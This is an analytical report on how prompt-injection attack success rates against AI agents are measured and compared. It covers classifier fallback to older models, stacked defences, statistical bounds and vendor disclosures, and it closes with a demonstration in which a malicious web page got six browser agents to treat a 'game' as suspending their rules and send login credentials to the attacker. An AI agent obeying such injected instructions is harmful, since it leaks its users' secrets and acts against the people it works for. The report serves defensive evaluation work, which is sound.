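Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts on a product with a fallback. In 800 of them, the injection is meant to obtain login credentials, and in the other 200 it is meant to make the agent insert an advertisement. The old and new models both follow 10% of the credential injections and none of the advertisement injections. The classifier sends all 800 credential attacks to the old model. The old model then has a 10% attack success rate and the new one has 0%, even though they are equally vulnerable.

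The selection could even hide successful attacks on the newer model. If Fable 5.1's cybersecurity check examines outputs, as Opus 5's does, it might be triggered when Fable 5.1 starts to follow an injection, and the request would go to Opus 4.8. The attempt would then count towards Opus 4.8's results instead of as a successful attack on Fable 5.1.

The first coding test is weak evidence against such explanations. Nine of the 40 scenarios produced no successful attacks, and all 369 direct answers could have come from those nine, since 369 is fewer than the number of attempts in two scenarios.

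The results with the stronger attacker are more convincing. If each attempt was a single request, the 2,826 direct answers came from at least 15 scenarios. Only two scenarios had no successful attack, so in at least 13, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 while Fable 5.1 answered other requests in the same scenario without following the injection. This is fairly good evidence that Fable 5.1 is more resistant to this attacker than Opus 4.8, though the classifier may still have left it with the milder versions of each attack.

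Gray Swan also trained both attackers against earlier Claude models and ran them unchanged on the new ones. The attacks may therefore suit Opus 4.8 better than Fable 5.1, and an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might succeed more often.

The cleanest way to compare the two models would be to take the requests that fell back and replay them on Fable 5.1 with the misuse classifiers off. Only Anthropic can do this, because it now requires outside testers to keep those classifiers on.

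### Browser, desktop and benchmark results

In other tests from the same month, some attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 without any fallback. These tests ran with the injection safeguards off but the misuse classifiers on. The browser and desktop rates below are approximate because they rely on Anthropic's rounded fallback shares.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Share that fell back | Success rate after fallback | Success rate without fallback |
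|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 1,100 attempts | 16% | 12% (21 successes) | 0.9% (8 successes) |
| Desktop, 2,800 attempts | 10% | 0.4% (1 success) | 0.04% (1 success) |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 7,124 runs | 23% | 0.06% (1 success) | 0.07% (4 successes) |

In the browser, fallbacks made up about a sixth of the attempts but almost three-quarters of the successful attacks. The choice of fallback model also seems to matter. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts, and 20 of those attacks succeeded, or about 17%. Opus 5 took over in 5%, and one succeeded, or about 2%. The comparison is rough because Opus 4.8 received the requests about cybersecurity and Opus 5 those about biology. The attacks were also developed against Opus 4.7, so they may transfer especially well to Opus 4.8.

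Only one attack got past auto mode in the browser test. Anthropic recorded it under Fable 5, but the product had fallen back to Opus 4.8 when the attack succeeded.

The Gray Swan benchmark is the main exception. Attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs that fell back and in 4 of 5,471 that didn't, so Anthropic concludes that fallback does not reduce resistance on this benchmark. But with only one success after fallback, the estimate is imprecise. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.34%.

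The two groups of runs also contain different tasks. Roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back, compared with under 10% in computer use and tool use. Most of the successful attacks were in computer use, where Fable 5.1 usually answered without falling back. It therefore faced a larger share of the scenarios where attacks tend to work, so similar overall rates don't show that the two models are equally resistant to the same attack.

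Fable 5's results on the benchmark are more informative because more attacks succeeded. It fell back to Opus 4.8 in 60% of runs, and attacks succeeded in 1.13% of those, compared with 1.43% of the runs Fable 5 handled itself. Opus 4.8 apparently resists the benchmark's fixed attacks well but does badly against an attacker that has practised on the test scenarios. A tester who used only the benchmark would conclude that fallback is harmless.

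### How one safeguard can weaken another

The cybersecurity classifier may be working as intended when it moves a suspicious request to an older model that would be less useful to a hacker. But if the suspicious text came from an injection, the switch may leave the user worse off, because the older model can be easier to hijack.

Tests of the separate parts can miss this problem. A test of the misuse classifier would count the handover as a success. A test of the new model without the classifier would never involve Opus 4.8, and a test of Opus 4.8 alone wouldn't show how often it answers for Fable 5.1. The effect appears only when all the safeguards run together, and testers can trace it to its cause only if they record which model answered each request. Outsiders may be able to record this by hand if the product displays a message whenever it switches models.

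Independent testers faced a similar problem when they measured Fable 5's general abilities. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers, which occurred on roughly 8% of tasks, in a single score. Vals AI published one set of scores with the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

Counting fallbacks as refusals in an injection test would make the product look better. If Fable 5.1 had refused every flagged request in the first coding test, its attack success rate would have been 0%, but it would also have refused 95% of the requests. A customer who chooses refusals over fallbacks may gain protection from injections but have much of their work left unfinished.

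paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, argues that the fallback sends the riskiest-looking requests to the least robust model. The coding and browser results support this concern. The benchmark results don't, and paddo's argument doesn't allow for the classifier's influence on which attacks each model faces. paddo is right, though, that customers buy the combination of model, classifier and fallback, not the model alone.

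Fallback can also affect behaviour unrelated to injections. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, Fable 5.1 with fallbacks scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but doesn't fall back. The older models that Fable fell back to answered some harmful requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused, although they were less capable of providing serious help.

Anthropic changed its approach to testing during 2026. In June, it assessed Mythos 5's resistance to injections and applied the conclusion to Fable 5 because the two share a model. Digital Applied (2026) cites a coding attack success rate of 0.41% from the June system card, far below the 9.70% for Fable 5 in September, when Anthropic counted fallbacks. Fallback alone can't explain the rise, because the June rate for Opus 4.8 was only 2.09%. Even a product that sent every request to Opus 4.8 should have scored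 about 2% under the June conditions, so the attacker or the test settings must have changed as well.

Changes to a misuse classifier can also distort comparisons between models. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on injection tests, but at the time Anthropic had also temporarily widened the safety margin of its cybersecurity safeguards. A wider margin can send more requests to a fallback model, so the comparison reflects the two models' own resistance only if fallbacks had little effect on either score. The same caution applies to any comparison with Fable 5.2.

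The measurement problem would arise in any product that chooses between models, whether for safety, speed or cost. If a rival's public endpoint switches models without the tester's knowledge, its benchmark score is also an average over several models, and a change in the switching rule could raise or lower that score without any new training.

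## Calculating what each safeguard contributes

When several safeguards protect a product, the overall attack success rate doesn't show how much each one contributed. A tester can find out by splitting the rate into steps. In a product with an injection detector and an action check, an attack has to get past the detector, then the model, then the check:

Product success rate = P(content passes the detector) × P(model complies, given that) × P(action is allowed, given both)

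This chain formula covers attacks that do harm through a tool call. If the agent might never open the malicious page, the formula also needs a first factor for the chance that it does. If the attack leaks data through the displayed answer, the last factor is instead the chance that the rendering and network rules let the data out.

### Why separately measured rates don't multiply

The word "given" means that each factor applies only to the attacks that got past the earlier layers. When a vendor instead tests every layer separately on the full set of attacks, multiplying the results gives the right answer only if the layers' failures are unrelated.

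In this invented example, a tester has 100 injected emails, 20 subtle and 80 crude. Tested alone, each of the three layers fails to stop 80% of the subtle emails and 5% of the crude ones. The table shows the average number of attacks remaining after each layer.

| | Subtle | Crude | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks sent | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Past the detector | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Past the model too | 12.8 | 0.2 | 13 |
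| Past the action check too | 10.24 | 0.01 | 10.25 |

Each layer alone fails on 20 of the 100 emails, so multiplying the separate rates gives 20% × 20% × 20% = 0.8%. The true rate is about 10%, almost 13 times as high. The detector removes most of the crude emails, so those that reach the model are mainly subtle, and the model complies with 65% of them instead of 20%. The action check then allows 79% of what remains. Multiplying the detector's 20% by these conditional rates gives the correct result, 20% × 65% × 79% ≈ 10%.

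In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic argues that its probes inspect incoming data while its action check inspects outgoing actions, so an attack must "defeat both independently". An attack does have to get past both, but their failures can still be related. If an injected request closely resembles the user's task, the probes may classify it as harmless and the action check may classify it as authorised. However, the action check in Claude Code never receives the injected text, so wording that evades the probes can't directly affect the check. Measuring how much their failures overlap requires testing both together.

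Multiplying the layers' separate effects can also make a product look worse than it is, if one layer is good at stopping what another misses. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four defences separately and together on a system of six cooperating agents. For attacks on the agent that coordinates the others, multiplication predicts a success rate of 1.3%, but the measured rate was 3.4%. For injections in tool outputs, it predicts 6.6%, and the measured rate was 4.6%. The tests used 50 payloads per type of attack, so each gap amounts to only a few attacks and could be due to chance. The paper's overall rate of 4.2% for the combined defences is also hard to reconcile with its rates for the four categories of attack, which average 3.2% under the weighting that reproduces its 31.2% baseline.

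### Recording where each attack stops

A tester with access to the harness can estimate the conditional rates by logging how far each attack gets. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a unique string in every injection and searched for it at each stage of 950 runs. In one scenario, an agent read a malicious web page and wrote a summary to shared memory. A second agent read the summary and sent a report.

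With GPT-5-mini, the string reached the summary in 3 of 20 runs, and in all three it then appeared in an outgoing message. The success rate for the whole chain is therefore 15% × 100% = 15%. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat, the string reached an outgoing message in all eight runs. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, it never reached the summary in 40 runs.

The final rate of 0% for the two Claude models therefore came entirely from the summary. It doesn't show whether the second agent would have refused an injection that reached it. Some pilot evidence from Wang suggests that Claude was less protective when it read memory written by another company's model, but with only three runs per combination, that result needs replication.

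Logging has the same limitation in any product with layered safeguards. If a detector removes 80 emails, the tester can't tell from the log how many of them the model would have ignored anyway. To find out, the tester could have the detector record which emails it flags without blocking them, or switch it off and repeat the test.

### Running the same attacks with a layer on and off

Switching a layer on and off isolates its effect only if nothing else changes. *PACE* (2026), for example, specifies the same test cases, target version and text-generation settings.

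Matched runs also make the comparison more precise. Suppose a tester runs the same 500 attacks with the layer on and with it off. Ten succeed both times, 40 succeed only with the layer off and 3 succeed only with it on, so the attack success rate falls from 10% to 2.6%. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 43 attacks whose outcome changed. If the layer had no effect, these should split roughly evenly, and 40 to 3 would be extremely unlikely. The three attacks that succeeded only with the layer on don't necessarily mean that it helped the attacker, since the model's output can change between runs.

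The tester should also check that the switch works. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used thinking after all, because a default in the API had changed and the tests had not set the option explicitly. Readers therefore could not learn what thinking contributed by comparing the columns with and without it, since both sets of runs had used thinking.

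Changing many things at once shows whether a whole design works, but not which changes made it work. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) compares an insecure single agent with a redesigned healthcare system that has several agents and several new protections. This is a reasonable test of the redesign, and the paper explicitly leaves each component's contribution out of scope.

A layer's contribution can also depend on which other layers are running. In the invented email example, the model alone lets through 20% of attacks. Adding either the detector or the action check lowers this to 13%, and adding both lowers it to 10.25%. The detector therefore lowers the rate by 7 percentage points when added to the model alone, but by only 2.75 when the action check is already running. A vendor deciding whether to remove the detector from the finished product needs the smaller figure.

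To calculate what each layer contributes, testers need to test every combination of layers that may interact. Two layers require four configurations, three require eight and ten require 1,024. Removing one layer at a time from the full product takes fewer tests, but it can mislead if two layers stop the same attacks. Removing either one then has no effect, so both look useless, and a vendor that removed both could lose all the protection they gave.

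Anthropic's September 2026 coding tests don't include the combination without the misuse classifiers, which caused most of Fable 5.1's requests to fall back to an older model. The published tables show the effect of the probes only with those classifiers on, so readers can't calculate from them how much the probes would add if Fable 5.1 answered every request itself. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers interact and is working on the problem.

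A layer may also contribute nothing on a surface it wasn't built for. One detector in Wang's experiments checked the agent's outgoing queries, but the injections arrived in incoming results. Attacks in two of the scenarios still succeeded every time with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat. Comparing results with the layer on and off on a single surface therefore measures its contribution only on that surface.

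### Legitimate tasks blocked

Every on-off test also needs runs without attacks, to measure how much the safeguard interferes with legitimate tasks. This is the drop in the share of those tasks that the agent completes when the safeguard is on.

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much testing this can require. The researchers put 13 defences in one harness and tested them on AgentDojo tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Choosing up to four of the 13 gives 19,045 possible stacks if different orders count separately, so they picked five stacks of four and tested every smaller combination within them, keeping the order fixed. Including the undefended agent, they tested 66 configurations, each with 40 ordinary runs and 240 attacked ones. They later wrote attacks tailored to three of the stacks.

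| Defences | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 14% to 44% |
| Content markers and a limit on available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Action check and a cleaner for tool results | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11% |
| Content markers, two cleaners and an action check | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8% |

The four safeguards together stopped every fixed attack, but the agent completed only 2 of the 40 ordinary tasks. The much lighter pair in the second row resisted tailored attacks at least as well and let the agent complete 31 tasks.

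The effects of the separate layers don't predict such a large drop in task completion. The stack of four consists of two pairs that Chen and colleagues also tested separately. The agent completed 57.5% of tasks with one pair and 50% with the other. If each pair had the same proportional effect in the full stack, the agent would have completed about 36%. Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between defences and only 6 to a single defence.

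One of their smaller experiments shows how such an interaction works. A user asks the agent to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. One defence marks outside text by adding a string of symbols. The next, a cleaner, removes anything that looks like a command but skips very short text. The added symbols make the title long enough for the cleaner to examine, so it deletes "Help" as a command and the agent writes only "me". Running the cleaner first prevents this. In the stack of four defences, preserving information about where cleaned text came from raised task completion from 5% to 35%, and still no fixed attack succeeded.

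Interactions can also reduce security. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) reports that several defences made agents more susceptible to injections, apparently by distracting the model.

If attacks are rare, even a small loss of legitimate tasks can outweigh the benefit of stopping attacks. The pair in the second row lowered the attack success rate by 12.9 percentage points and the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 2.5 points. If one task in 1,000 contained an injection, then in 100,000 tasks the pair would stop about 13 successful attacks and cause about 2,500 legitimate tasks to fail. That could be worthwhile if each attack emptied a bank account, but hardly if it inserted an advertisement. The 2.5-point loss is uncertain because it is a single task out of 40. With two other models, the loss was 15 points.

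Safeguards can also slow an agent down. Tasks took 15 seconds on average without defences and more than 15 minutes with the action check and cleaner in the table's third row.

### The September 2026 coding results

Anthropic's coding tests, with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, are a good example of an on-off comparison on recent models. These are the results for the earlier, weaker version of Gray Swan's automated attacker:

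| Model | Attempts, probes off | Attempts, probes on | Scenarios, probes off | Scenarios, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, thinking | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5, thinking | 9.70% | 2.42% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, no thinking | 3.61% | 0.42% | 29 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
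| Claude Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.15% | 0.20% | 4 of 40 | 7 of 40 |

These are the results for the stronger version:

| Model | Attempts, probes off | Attempts, probes on | Scenarios, probes off | Scenarios, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, thinking | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5, thinking | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
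| Claude Opus 5, no thinking | 84.94% | 17.00% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, thinking | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no thinking | 40.30% | 37.51% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes made most scenarios much harder to attack on Fable 5.1, but only two more scenarios withstood all 200 attempts. Without probes, the attacker succeeded about 4,550 times in 38 scenarios, an average of roughly 120 out of 200 attempts in each. With probes, it succeeded 77% fewer times, about 1,024 in 36 scenarios, an average of roughly 28 in each.

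The probes would therefore help a lot against someone who sends one email to thousands of people, but very little against someone who can make 200 attempts on a single target. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get that many attempts, because they don't know the target's setup and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection.

The probes also change which model looks safest. Among the models with thinking on, Sonnet 5 has the lowest attempt-level rate without probes, at 19.47%, compared with 56.87% for Fable 5.1. With probes, Fable 5.1 has the lowest rate, at 12.80%, and Sonnet 5 is second at 15.76%. Opus 5 moves from last to third.

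Dividing the attack success rate with probes by the rate without them gives a rough estimate of the share of otherwise successful attacks that the probes missed. With thinking on, that share is 23% for Fable 5.1, 20% for Opus 5 and 81% for Sonnet 5. As in the desktop tests, the attacks that work on some models may be subtler than those that work on others. The probes may also differ between models, especially if they read a model's internal activity. And the attacker may have written different attacks with the probes on, so the two rates may not cover the same attacks.

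The change in first place is less certain than the large drop for Fable 5.1. It appears only in the attempt-level rates. With probes on, attacks still succeeded in one fewer scenario for Sonnet 5 than for Fable 5.1. The change also doesn't occur with the earlier attacker, against which Sonnet 5 has the lowest rate with or without probes.

Neither table has a column for ordinary coding tasks. Readers can see how many attacks the probes stopped but not how much legitimate work they interrupted, so the tables alone can't show whether a more sensitive probe would be an improvement.

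### Why 8,000 attempts are not 8,000 independent tests

The earlier attacker's roughly 164 successes against Fable 5.1 with probes all came from 18 of the 40 scenarios, an average of about nine each. If every attempt had the same independent 2.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts at a scenario would be 1 − (1 − 0.0205)^200, or about 98%. The attacker would then be expected to succeed in about 39 scenarios.

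The scenarios differ in difficulty, so results cluster by scenario, and 200 more attempts at one scenario give less information than 200 attempts spread over new ones.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction for this, the design effect:

Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of attempts, m is the number in each cluster and ρ measures how similar the results within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 200 attempts per scenario and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the denominator is 20.9, so 8,000 attempts carry about as much information as 383 independent ones.

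With an effective sample of 383 for each model, chance could easily explain the reversal between Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5, a gap between 12.80% and 15.76%, though it could not plausibly do so if all 8,000 attempts were independent. Comparing the models scenario by scenario would be more precise because both faced the same 40 scenarios, but the system card gives only totals.

Small differences also call for caution. The increase from 0.15% to 0.20% for Sonnet 5 without thinking is about four more successful attacks in 8,000 attempts, which is very weak evidence that the probes did any harm.

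A tester who has the full records can avoid guessing ρ by resampling whole clusters, as *PACE* does when several attacks share a task. For the coding test, this would mean drawing 40 scenarios at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keeping all 200 results for each. The tester would then calculate the success rate and repeat the process thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. *Why Trust Your Agent?* replayed the same 20 scenarios on all five of its models, so it handles a similar problem by counting how many models each scenario succeeded against.

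### What a result of zero supports

With auto mode on, none of the 1,100 attempts in the browser evaluation succeeded against Fable 5.1. To find the highest true success rate reasonably consistent with this result, a tester looks for the p at which n independent attempts would produce no success 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is no higher than about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. For 1,100 attempts, that limit is about 0.27%.

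But the 1,100 attempts consisted of ten in each of 110 scenarios. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, it is safer to count each scenario as one trial. With n = 110, the upper bound is about 2.7%, ten times as high. This bound is also for a slightly different quantity, the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

The bound is much looser for the contribution of auto mode alone. Only the ten scenarios where attacks had worked without safeguards count as evidence for it, which puts the upper bound at about 26%. Auto mode could leave about a quarter of the vulnerable scenarios open to attack and still have a 5% chance of producing this result.

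A result of zero successful attacks is more informative if the same attacks are known to work on a weaker system. Kaur recommends checking this with a positive control, a reference model that testers already know can fail in the relevant way. In an on-off design, the runs without the safeguard serve as the positive control. If the attacks fail in those runs too, a zero with the safeguard on shows nothing about the safeguard.

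The bounds of 0.27% and 2.7% apply only to attacks like those in the browser evaluation, and nobody had adapted those attacks to get past auto mode. Kaur points out that a clean result on one kind of input sets no upper limit on failures with another, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike.

Chen and colleagues' action check and cleaner stopped all 240 fixed attacks, which would give an upper bound of about 1.2% on the attack success rate if the runs were independent. But attacks designed for that stack succeeded 11% of the time. In a separate test, an automated search with at most five attempts per task got past each of the three stacks, though on only one of the eight or ten tasks it tried.

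More attempts help only if the attacker uses them to find something new. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one prompt-based defence leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds with an adaptive attacker and 3.8% over 277 rounds. The rule of three doesn't apply to such a test, because each attempt builds on the last. By Kaur's definition, a hundred attempts made this way by one expert count as a single trial. A second trial needs a different attacker who knows nothing about the first one's results.

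## Why researchers and vendors report numbers that cannot be compared

In spring 2026, four large AI developers described how well their models or tools resisted injections, and no two used the same kind of test. VentureBeat, a technology news site, set the disclosures side by side.

| Developer | What it tested | Result | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 browser environments | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them | Share of attempts that succeeded |
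| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 against known attacks through connectors | 0.963 | Robustness score (higher is better) |
| Meta | Two guardrails on the public benchmark AgentDojo | 17.6% without them, 1.75% with both | Attack success rate |
| Google | No injection test in its Gemini 3 documents | None | None |

Anthropic's figures are for Opus 4.8 with thinking on, after professional testers made ten attempts in each environment. OpenAI's test includes connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email.

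If OpenAI's score is the share of attacks the model resisted, GPT-5.5's failure rate was 3.7%. That doesn't show it was eight times safer than Opus 4.8 without safeguards, because OpenAI used attacks it already knew, which are usually easier to resist than new ones. Rates also vary by surface. In coding, against a different attacker, Opus 4.8's rate was 7.03%, less than a quarter of its browser rate.

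A robustness score can also make a large change look small. The fall from GPT-5.4-thinking's 0.998 on the connectors test to 0.963 looks minor, but it means the failure rate rose from about 0.2% to 3.7%.

Meta's percentages are attack success rates, like Anthropic's, but they describe two tools that developers can add to an agent, not the performance of any Meta product. The tools are a classifier called PromptGuard 2 and an auditor called AlignmentCheck. The percentages may not hold for other attacks, since PromptGuard 2 caught only 22% of the attacks in Perplexity's BrowseSafe comparison.

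According to a VentureBeat comparison, Google's model card for Gemini 3 described "increased resistance to prompt injections" relative to previous models but gave no absolute attack success rates by surface. A relative improvement is hard to use alone, because halving the rate could mean going from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%.

Google had been more specific in 2025. SecurityWeek reports that one type of adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Even these rates would be hard to compare with Anthropic's, which are shares of attempts at fixed scenarios. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a method in which an automated attacker builds an injection and Google tests it on a varied set of conversations the attacker has never seen. A rate measured this way is the share of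 those conversations in which the injection extracts private information.

Anthropic's figures were the highest that any of the four companies published that spring, mostly because Anthropic published more. Its document covered four surfaces, with and without safeguards, and included older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 50.7% in the same browser test. VentureBeat argues that the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 is the most solid evidence the four companies published, even though it looks like a liability, and that seems right. Buyers may still see it as a liability and reward the companies that disclose least.

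### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6

OpenAI has since dropped the connectors test because recent models had saturated it, so no GPT-6 score continues the series that ran from 0.998 to 0.963. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, contains three other results that bear on injection. Here they are as attack success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacks, average per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
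| Gray Swan's fixed attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |

Astra's rate is about an eighteenth of Sol's on OpenAI's own attacks and about a third of Sol's on Gray Swan's. Part of the difference probably comes from training. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and also used GPT-Red in its own test, so that test may be closer to what Astra was trained on. OpenAI describes the version of Astra tested on Gray Swan's attacks as "safeguards-enabled", so some of the improvement there may come from outside the model.

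The message-board result is easy to miss because OpenAI reports it under alignment rather than prompt injection. In that test, an agent with a browsing task could reach a board filled with instructions to do things like disclose private information. OpenAI designed and repeatedly revised the test to bring out bad behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often Sol would fail in ordinary use.

The choice of test can reverse the ranking of one company's models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the results OpenAI added to its GPT-5.6 system card on August 3. Anthropic had published Gray Swan's results for the same three models in July.

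| Model | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna is the safest of the three by OpenAI's figures, but Sol is the safest by Gray Swan's. The gaps in OpenAI's test are under one percentage point and may be partly noise. The gaps in Gray Swan's are much larger, and they matter more to anyone worried about an attacker who can repeatedly try attacks that have worked elsewhere.

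Attack success rates depend on the attacker as much as on the benchmark. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on its own copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers had found one in 13%. A report that named only the model and the scenarios could correctly give either number.

OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to ChatGPT users on October 7. 鲍's report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives their scores for resisting indirect injections as 97.13% and 95.80%, which are failure rates of 2.87% and 4.20%. Luna's failure rate was 2.94% in GPT-5.6, but the increase may not mean that the model got worse. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its safety scores from different cards generally aren't comparable, because the datasets,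 graders and policies behind them change. The warning accompanies a different set of tests, but the reason applies here too.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, covers GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than GPT-6 Astra. The September figures for GPT-6 Astra shouldn't be quoted for the newer model.

### Claude Opus 5 in July and September

The same model's score can also change over time. In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that an attacker on Gray Swan's benchmark had a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts. In September, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. The figures for two other models also rose.

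| Model | July version, within 15 attempts | September version, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The Decoder reported the July figure for Fable 5, and OpenAI reported the September figure for Sol. OpenAI's set contained 1,810 attacks, close to Anthropic's 1,804.

Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark between the two cards, from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. In July, Anthropic ran the Claude models without additional safeguards. By September, it required outside testers to keep its misuse classifiers on, so the older Opus 4.8 answered some requests meant for Opus 5.

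The new attacks must explain part of the increase, because Sol's rate also rose and Anthropic's fallback can't have affected it. Fallback may explain why the Claude rates more than doubled while Sol's rose by only about a third, but it is unlikely to account for all of Opus 5's increase. Opus 4.8 had a rate of 5.5% on the July attacks, so roughly 80% of Opus 5's runs would have had to fall back to it to raise Opus 5's rate from 2.0% to 4.8%. Only 60% of Fable 5's runs fell back on this benchmark, even though its requests fell back much more often than Opus 5's in the coding test.

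Comparisons between companies changed too. In July, Anthropic wrote that an attack was ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5. In the September figures, the ratio is less than six. Each ratio is correct for the attacks and test conditions used.

Opus 5's other scores didn't all move the same way. These are with thinking on and the injection safeguards off:

| Test of Opus 5 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
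|---|---|---|
| Coding, share of attempts | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Computer use, share of attempts | 0.54% | 0.18% |
| Browser, share of attempts | 3.70% | 2.09% |

Fallback is the most likely cause of the rise in coding. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the coding requests, and its own rate in the July card was 7.03%. Sonnet 5, which never fell back, had nearly identical results in both cards. That suggests the attacker hadn't become stronger, unless Anthropic carried the July result over. In computer use, successes fell from 15 to 5 in 2,800 attempts, and all of them came from a single scenario each time, so the change means very little.

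Between July and September, Anthropic reduced its browser test from 129 scenarios to 110. That could explain the fall in Opus 5's rate, but something else must have changed too. In July, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios. In September, attacks on Fable 5, which has the same weights, succeeded in 18 of 110. Even if all 19 removed scenarios had been among the 71, there would still have been 52 with successful attacks. Anthropic called the July evaluation adaptive but said that the September one reused attacks first made against Opus 4.7, so the attacks may have differed.

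A configuration error had a larger effect than any of these changes. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 without thinking followed injections in 0.39% of computer-use attempts. Gray Swan later found that such runs had used thinking, and the corrected September rate was 3.57%, about nine times as high. The with-thinking rate fell over the same period, so the correction probably explains nearly all of the increase.

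The July card also changes which of Fable 5's coding results can be compared. The 0.41% that Digital Applied cited from June matches Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5 with the injection probes on, and the 2.09% for Opus 4.8 was also measured with probes. Both should therefore be compared with Fable 5's September figure with probes, 2.42%, rather than the 9.70% without them. Since Opus 4.8 answered 99% of Fable 5's requests, fallback can explain most of the rise from 0.41% to 2.42% after all.

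Results with safeguards on also vary between reports. VentureBeat's figure of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 in the browser would be about six successful attacks in 1,290 attempts. In July, Anthropic reported one success, or 0.08%, with auto mode on, while the rate without safeguards was still 31.5%. Anthropic may have improved the safeguards in the meantime, but with so few successes, the difference could also be due to chance.

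### One working attack and a low average rate

Outside researchers often publish demonstrations of an attack instead of success rates. In June 2026, the browser security company LayerX showed that one technique worked on six AI browsers and plugins. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, describes how a malicious web page got the agents to act as if they were playing a game in which the usual rules didn't apply. All six then copied login credentials from a code repository and sent them to the attacker. The credentials in the demonstration were a harmless text file.

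LayerX gave this account of the vendors' responses:

| Vendor and product | Response |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT Atlas) | Fixed the problem |
| Anthropic (Claude extension) | Attempted a fix, which LayerX says failed |
| Perplexity (Comet) | Closed the report without acting |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | Did not respond |

A month later, Anthropic reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. The two results are compatible because LayerX had found one attack that worked on the June version of the extension, and Anthropic had tested its own collection of attacks on a newer model with a particular set of safeguards.

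Even a single version of a product can have a low average attack success rate and still be vulnerable to a particular attack. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 different injections equally often. One works nine times out of ten and the other 999 never work, so the average success rate is 0.09%. An attacker who has found the one that works succeeds 90% of the time, and if a thousand users' agents read the attacker's page, about 900 of them are hijacked.

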